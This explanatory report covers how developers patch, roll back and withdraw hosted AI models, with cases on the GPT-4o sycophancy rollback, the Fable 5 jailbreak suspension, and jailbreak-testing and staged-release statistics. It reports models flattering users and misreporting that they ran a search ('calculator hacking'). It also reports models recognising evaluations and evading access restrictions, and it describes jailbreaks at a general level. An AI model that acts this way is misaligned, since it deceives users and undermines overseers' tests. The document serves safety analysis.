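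Once the attack had started, Microsoft went further and published a patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting in 2014, but each owner still had to install it. A British security researcher did the most to limit the attack by registering, on the first day, a web address that the malicious program checked before spreading. New copies that could reach the address shut down, even on machines whose owners had done nothing.

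### What sets the speed of correction

| Case | When a fix was ready | Who had to approve it | Who installed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | 7 days after Tesla agreed to a recall | Nobody in advance | Tesla, remotely |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 20 months after the grounding | The FAA, and regulators abroad | Airlines, before carrying passengers |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes after the faulty file | Nobody | CrowdStrike, or customers' staff if a machine kept crashing |
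| WannaCry | 59 days before the attack | Nobody | Each computer's owner or supplier |

Software made fast correction possible in all four cases, but it doesn't explain the differences between them. Much of the 737 MAX delay was due to the approval rule. No such rule applied to the WannaCry patch, which was delayed by the people responsible for installing it. How many units a fix reaches also depends largely on who controls installation. Tesla reached 98.8% of its cars because owners had very little to do. Aviation regulators got a similar result because airlines, which had to install the fix themselves, could not fly the aircraft until they had.

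Neither factor explains the longest delay in the Tesla case, which was the more than two years NHTSA and Tesla took to reach the decision. Tesla then needed a week to start sending its update. Part of the two years was spent establishing that a pattern of crashes pointed to a defect in the car as well as to careless drivers. That work would have been just as hard if the remedy had been a new steering wheel.

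Hosted AI models are most like CrowdStrike's threat files, because developers generally need no approval to change them. But a bad update to a hosted model doesn't leave millions of customers with computers that won't start.

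## Patching, rolling back and withdrawing a hosted AI model

Developers can change the instructions and filters around a misbehaving hosted model faster than they can replace its weights. They often make these quicker changes first, to limit the harm while they prepare a better remedy.

### The remedies

In rough order of speed:

1. Editing the standing instructions. Before each conversation the developer gives the model a block of text, called the system prompt, which users normally don't see. Rewriting it takes minutes. It can change the model's tone or steer it away from a subject, but the model keeps the habits and knowledge it acquired in training, and these may resurface in a long or unusual conversation.
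2. Adding or retuning a classifier. A developer can make an existing classifier stricter almost at once. Training a new one for a newly discovered kind of misuse takes days or weeks, because it needs examples of what to block and what to let through. It can stop dangerous answers from reaching users, though the model behind it can still produce them.
3. Restricting accounts or features. The developer can close an account, limit a model to vetted customers or switch off a function such as web access. This works against particular users or uses and does little about a fault that shows up in everyone's conversations.
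4. Rolling back. The developer puts the previous version back on its servers. This removes every fault the update introduced, even those nobody has found yet. It also removes the update's improvements and brings back the old version's faults.
5. Retraining. The developer fine-tunes the model again to discourage the fault and then tests it like any other release, which usually takes weeks. Retraining can correct the model's own tendencies instead of hiding them, but it can also create new faults.
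6. Ending access. This removes the danger along with every legitimate use. An emergency shutdown takes only hours. It comes last because developers are reluctant to do it, and because they usually announce planned retirements weeks or months ahead.

A classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that the classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It then stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 innocent ones. If a lower threshold raises the two rates to 99% and 2%, it stops four more harmful requests and about 15,000 more innocent ones. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all the requests a stricter classifier blocks are innocent.

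### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI rolled out an update to it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please the user is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks.

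By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours, to keep the service stable. Most users had the faulty version for roughly four days, with the revised prompt in place for about the last day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback.

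The fault came from the way OpenAI trains its updates. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, such as whether it is correct, safe or popular with users. The total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Each s is the score on one signal, and each w is the weight the developer gives it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher if only the main signal counts. If thumbs are added with a weight of 0.6, the honest answer gets 1.20 and the flattering one 1.24, so training now favours flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked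 beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Results from offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions, were generally good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it, but the test largely measured approval, and the model's defect was that it was too good at winning approval. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

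Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model before launch, reported that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable numbers and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

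- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely
- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some volunteers try certain updates early
- announce even small updates and their known limitations

OpenAI did not announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its subsequent changes are sensible, though the only evidence that it needed them is a failure that its own experts had partly noticed. OpenAI attributes the decision to launch to the positive user data, but doesn't say whether knowing that it could reverse the update made the decision easier.

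### When users resist a withdrawal

Users welcomed OpenAI's rollback but objected when it next tried to replace GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Complaints spread within hours. Some people had built their work around the old model, and others had come to treat it as a companion. By 10 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would bring GPT-4o back, and he called the sudden removal of models people relied on a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI restored it for paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any later removal, VentureBeat reported.

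Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August. About 13% described depending on the model for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these private grievances into a collective protest, although the data only show which kinds of language tended to occur together. The posts came from just 381 accounts and can't show how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users agreed with the protesters.

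OpenAI could change what GPT-4o's users received without removing the model. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had selected. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #Keep4o posts up to March 2026 and found that people objected to changes like this as well as to the loss of the model.

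OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having announced the date 15 days earlier. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), but 0.1% of 700 million people is 700,000. Platformer had argued the previous August that people deserve several months to move to another model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Some software developers also lost the version they were using. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the continually updated GPT-4o from its API four days after the ChatGPT retirement, and the newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024. OpenAI can return users to an earlier model, but they can't switch back themselves unless it keeps that model running.

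Part of what users missed was GPT-4o's warmth, which was close to what OpenAI was trying to reduce. The company presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. When a company fixes a hosted model, some users will prefer the old behaviour and can sometimes press the company into reversing the fix. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 as part of a product launch and didn't claim that the model was urgently dangerous, so the case is weak evidence of how users would react to a withdrawal on safety grounds.

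### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced a more abrupt withdrawal in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, because the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

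Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak to Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

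A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. An official later told Axios that this was what the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had wanted.

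Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow, consisting essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

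The government disagreed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or remove the model and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. He argued that a way around the barrier between the public and a cyberweapon was serious by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official accused the company of "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

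Some of the distrust predated the jailbreak. Officials had objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off one global telecommunications company at the government's request, a source close to it told Herrera and Nolan. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report they cite.

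Outside experts mostly thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, which is a reason for some caution. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that other security specialists wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treated the severity as unresolved two weeks after the shutdown.

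The published evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak produced. But officials also worried about what a similar technique might unlock next in a model whose hacking ability they thought no other model matched. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it has not published them, so outsiders can't judge that concern.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier. According to the same official, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and demanded more. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be accurate if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted this particular gap closed.

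On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly 19 days after it had gone offline. Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how well it will block new techniques. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also stops more harmless programming requests, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that Fable 5 had become worse since its first release.

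Switching the model off took hours, but agreeing to switch it back on took weeks, partly because nobody had settled in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown or what repair would be sufficient. The demand to take the models down came in June, before the two sides had agreed on how serious the problem was. CNAS proposed that the government assess how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how long a task it can sustain, how dangerous the resulting material is and how easily others can obtain the technique. Anthropic began drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Such a scale would let officials ask for a patch or a shutdown depending on how serious the jailbreak is.

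Anthropic objected to "recalling" a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most industries would call this a withdrawal, because customers had no copies to return.

### Who can order a model off the market

No American agency has the general power over AI models that NHTSA has over cars. Commerce relied on export law instead, sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that certain exports need a licence. Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

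*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

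Both grounds depend on treating use of a model over the internet as an export. That is a weak point, because Commerce had advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that Commerce may not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

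The government can also limit a release without issuing an order. According to Mayer Brown, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners on 26 June because the government had asked it to. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear and transparent procedures.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has a narrower remedy. In settlements over misused personal data, it has required companies to delete the models they trained on that data. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum had to delete its face-recognition models. The remedy is a penalty for how a company obtained its data, so it would not help much with a jailbreak.

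Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider ignores a request, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026.

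The EU AI Act defines recalling an AI system to include disabling its use, so Anthropic's use of "recall" for the June shutdown would be correct in Europe. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities investigate most other AI products.

European data protection authorities had already shown that they could interrupt access to a hosted model. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

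## Whether a fix to an AI model holds

A rollback returns users to a version of the model that millions of people have already tried, so the developer knows most of its faults. After a patch, the developer has to run tests to check whether the fault has gone and what else has changed, because the patched version is new.

### Patching code and patching a neural network

A programmer who finds an error like CrowdStrike's, where the software read past the end of a list, can add a line that checks the list's length and show by reasoning that the error will never recur. Code patches often cause new faults because the parts of a large program depend on each other, but programmers can usually trace a new fault to the lines that caused it.

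The AI models discussed here are neural networks, in which a tendency to flatter people or a willingness to explain how to make a poison depends on very many weights. The same weights also help the model do unrelated things, such as translate French. To fix a fault inside the model, the developer collects examples of bad answers and better ones, then trains the model until the better ones become more likely. This training may also change unrelated behaviour, and nobody can predict exactly how far the improvement will extend to requests that differ from the examples.

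A fix to an AI model usually makes a fault rarer without removing it. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, leaving 20–35% of them.

In the formula for harm, this patch had complete reach (r = 1) and an effectiveness e of 0.65 to 0.80. At 0.65, it did about as well as an average American car recall that fully repairs the cars it reaches. After a car recall, the remaining danger is all in the unrepaired cars, and owners can look up whether theirs is one of them. But after the ChatGPT update, every user in distress still had some chance of a bad answer and couldn't know beforehand whether they would get one.

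A low failure rate also protects less well against people who want the model to fail, because they can keep trying. If an attack works with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to get around a fix has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks a request once will probably block it again, and a developer can notice many attempts from one account and close it. The developer needs records to notice them. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect repeated attempts that a check on a single request would miss, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Microsoft took the model off the list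 available to its own staff because keeping these records conflicted with its data rules.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what it unlocks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets the model to do something that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, so the attacker doesn't need a new trick for every request.

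Minor jailbreaks exist because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and gave Fable 5 a much larger one than any earlier model. A request that gets past the classifier will therefore often be harmless. Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 in this category, including the one from Amazon that preceded the model's suspension. American officials disagreed with the company's assessment of its own product.

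A developer can patch a known jailbreak technique fairly well. Anthropic's new classifier stops the technique from Amazon's report almost every time, and the company says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. But Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks, and thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model immune to them.

Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, so the trade-off is hard to judge from outside. If a programmer sends 200 harmless requests a day and the share blocked rises from 0.5% to 2%, interruptions rise from one a day to four, which the programmer will probably notice. The problem is especially hard in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step both in repairing it and in attacking it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests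 frontier models, has pointed out that subjects with fewer innocent uses may be easier to protect without obstructing anyone.

A better classifier or a better-trained model can block more attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. OpenAI says GPT-6 resists attempts to bypass its safety training better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer requests unnecessarily, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. GPT-6.2, which reached paying ChatGPT users in November 2026, resists jailbreaks even better but refuses slightly more legitimate requests in tests with difficult prompts, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

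### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and record how much expert time they need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. Testers needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours and a new method for the later one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

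AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It says systems have become more resistant to jailbreaks because of extra layers of protection and companies' efforts to find and patch universal jailbreaks quickly. Patching therefore seems to help, though no patch has permanently prevented universal jailbreaks.

The UK government summarised the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but the figure comes from two systems, which AISI does not name, and may not reflect a general trend. AISI's other results vary widely. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its team of testers (Davies, 2025), reports that the testers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some developers' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others'. It also contrasts five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

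More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. Using attacks from a public competition, AISI found that models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted the attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A company that relaxed this effort could release a smarter model with weaker protection.

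Results from 2026 are harder to compare. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's testers had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, close to the seven hours of the earlier test, which covered a different subject. According to InfoQ, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before Anthropic released it in June and didn't find one, though AISI had made progress towards one in early testing. Hours spent by outsiders in a bounty programme aren't equivalent to hours spent by AISI's specialists, so these figures don't show how much harder Fable 5 was to defeat.

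Expert time may also become a poorer measure of the effort an attack takes, because a machine can keep working while the expert does something else. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Safeguards that take longer to break are still useful. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay when dangerous uses become cheap and common, which gives defenders time to prepare. But if one successful attacker publishes the method, the delay ends early for everyone unless the developer patches the weakness first.

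### The GPT-6 Luna update

A patch can also make a model worse at something unrelated, and a developer can lose ground on an old problem by moving to a new model, even one that is better in most respects. In early October 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, with GPT-6 Luna. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the new model had better factual accuracy on almost every measure but poorer results on self-harm, gore and sexual content. The score on a test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in users under 18 fell from 0.927 to 0.734.

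GPT-6 Luna also gave longer answers than GPT-5.6 Luna, averaging 5,289 characters on one of OpenAI's medical tests, up from 2,920. On 29 October OpenAI updated the model to be more concise and flatter users less, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. The update went to users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and to people using ChatGPT without an account. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans get it only after using up their allowance of GPT-6 messages.

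Infobae (2026) compared the two versions using the addendum that OpenAI published with the update. The updated version made more factual errors than the one of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. Its average answer on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, was about 12% shorter. It also scored lower on every health test that Infobae lists:

| OpenAI test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
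|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the drop of about three points on MentalHealthBench probably isn't. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97, and if the old version's was similar, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4.

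Shorter answers might lose marks because they leave out useful points, although OpenAI adjusts the main score for length. Brevity explains the factual errors less well, because an omission isn't a factual error. OpenAI may have changed weights that affected both style and accuracy. It was able to measure the side effect before release and published the result, which it failed to do with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But a developer can measure a side effect without knowing how to remove it.

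Outsiders can see some of the update's drawbacks, but OpenAI published less about its benefits. According to the AI news site Mixed, cited by Infobae, the company's announcement included no sample conversations or comparative results to show that the model had become less flattering.

The GPT-4o rollback removed one unusually sycophantic version, but a milder form of the same fault was still common across the industry almost a year later. In March, a Stanford study in *Science* found that 11 models, including ChatGPT, took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than human advisers did, Tom's Guide reports. On 14 October, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing features that make ChatGPT extremely sycophantic in order to keep people using it.

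Updates can also improve accuracy. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that answers containing a factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, on demanding questions about finance, medicine and law. However, this compares two different models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI can correct one behavior of an existing model without affecting others.

### Inspecting the repair

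A mechanic who replaces an airbag inflator can see that the old one is gone. Engineers can test-fire a sample of the new inflators, and the results are good evidence about the rest because the factory makes them all to one design. The repair may still not last. Some early Takata repairs used new inflators of the same basic type, and carmakers later had to replace those too, though they knew what they had fitted and in which cars.

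A developer can test a patched model on only a sample of what users might ask. The tests can also be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In one of OpenAI's October evaluations, GPT-6 Sol got around a restriction on its access in 28% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9%, each less often than its predecessor, 华尔街见闻 reports. But OpenAI found that the models increasingly recognised evaluations and often justified forbidden actions on the grounds that the environment was artificial, so it is unclear how closely the results match real use. Inflators can't recognise a test, but Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a laboratory test.

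Patching an AI model is more like updating Tesla's Autopilot than replacing an airbag inflator, because only later crashes could show whether the Autopilot update had worked.

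## Staged release and what it can detect

Developers can't inspect a new model the way a mechanic inspects an airbag inflator, so they discover many faults only when people start using it. In a staged release, developers give access to a small or vetted group first and widen it as evidence comes in. Fewer people then encounter a fault before the developers find it.

### Forms of staged release

A small user trial may be an A/B test or early access for volunteers. In a gradual rollout, the developer releases the new version to all users in batches, so it can stop partway. That helps only if the developer notices a fault before the rollout ends. OpenAI recognised the problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update two days after the rollout had ended.

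A developer can also restrict a model to vetted partners. This helps mainly by keeping a dangerous ability from people the developer hasn't vetted, and less by finding faults. It also gives the partners time to prepare before others have the ability.

Drug companies were staging releases long before AI developers. The sizes below are typical for American trials.

| Drug stage | People | Closest equivalent for a hosted model |
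|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, which looks for a safe dose | 20 to 100 volunteers | Limited use by the developer's own staff |
| Phase 2, which looks for benefits and common side effects | Up to several hundred patients | Expert testers and vetted partners |
| Phase 3, which compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment | 300 to 3,000 patients | A trial with a small share of users |
| Monitoring after approval | Everyone who takes the drug | Gradual rollout and monitoring of live traffic |

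A chatbot trial may last days, whereas Phase 3 drug trials often last a year or more. But after release, AI developers can search their own traffic for faults, while doctors and patients report only a fraction of a drug's side effects to the FDA.

### The rule of three

Suppose a trial ends without a single case of some harmful event. The event may still be possible, and a short calculation shows how common it could be. If each use produces the event with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no case in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the trial leaves reasonably open is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

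(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a trial of size n produces no cases of a problem, the rule of three gives about 3/n as the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, a trial of that size would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be much lower than 3/n, or zero.

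A drug that causes no liver failure in 3,000 trial patients could still cause it in 1 patient in 1,000. Similarly, a chatbot that never gives a certain kind of bad response in 100,000 trial conversations could still give it in about 1 in 33,000. At that rate, a billion conversations a day after release would produce about 30,000 such responses daily. That might be tolerable for rude remarks, but not for usable instructions for making a poison.

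To be confident of no more than one case a day, the developer would need 3 billion conversations without one, which is three full days of everybody's use. No small trial can provide that, but a hosted service gathers evidence quickly. A trial with 1% of the traffic in this example covers 10 million conversations a day, so it passes 100,000 in under 15 minutes. After a week without a case, it has covered 70 million, and the highest plausible rate is about 1 in 23 million. Delaying full release by a week therefore lowers the plausible maximum from 30,000 cases a day to 43.

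### Where the rule fails

The calculation assumes that someone would recognise the event. If reviewers catch only a share d of cases, the limit becomes 3/(dn). With 100,000 conversations and reviewers who catch one case in ten, the rate could be as high as 1 in 3,300. If nobody is looking for the event, d is zero and the trial sets no limit on the rate, however many people take part. Nobody was looking for sycophancy in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

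A short trial also can't detect harm that develops slowly. A hundred thousand conversations in one afternoon don't show what six months of daily use does to a lonely person. Adding users doesn't solve this, just as giving a drug to more patients for a week would not show what it does in a year. If the harm also happens to people who don't use the product, as heart attacks and mental health crises do, the developer needs a comparison group as well as a count of cases.

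Trial users may differ from later users. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and vetted partners are mostly professionals with a reputation to protect. Conversations with the same person also aren't independent. If 5,000 people hold the 100,000 conversations and the fault appears only with certain kinds of people, the relevant sample size is 5,000, and as many as 1 person in 1,700 could be affected.

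Attackers are the hardest case because they search for failures instead of running into them by chance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times in the 16 years before one of Anthropic's models found the flaw. If those runs had been a random sample of ordinary use, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 1.7 million. That rate would reassure people watching videos, but an attacker who knows which input triggers the flaw can use it every time.

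### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

An evaluation usually records whether an answer was harmful, which gives little information when harmful answers are rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces the harmful answer. Even a prompt that a model almost always refuses has some small chance of producing it. A developer can often calculate that chance directly, because the model computes a probability for each possible next word.

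The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the worst prompts get worse in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then approximately

−ln Q(n) = c n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants that the developer estimates from the ten worst prompts in its test. As an invented example, suppose that the worst 1% of prompts succeed at least once in a million tries, and the worst 0.1% at least once in 10,000. The left-hand side is then 13.8 for n = 100 and 9.2 for n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to success rates of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer could run the 1,000-prompt test, see no harmful answer, and still learn that the full release will probably include a prompt that works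 once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes and models they tried, forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the method guessed too low about a third of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast is much better than just finding no failures in a test. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt, so it addresses the problem of scale but not the problem of different users.

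OpenAI approaches that second problem with real conversations. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an existing model, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count how often the replacements contain misbehavior. Users never receive these replacements, so the developer gets some of the evidence of a staged release without exposing anyone to the new model.

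OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series. Its forecasts of how often a fault would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Across these releases, OpenAI could compare the simulation with its usual tests in 13 cases where the rate of some type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases. The usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were correct in 7.

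The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but tells the user it ran a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI write that errors this large currently limit how far anyone can rely on the method. They trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

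OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, an event at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The 1.3 million conversations also excluded those of business customers, API users and anyone who had attached a file.

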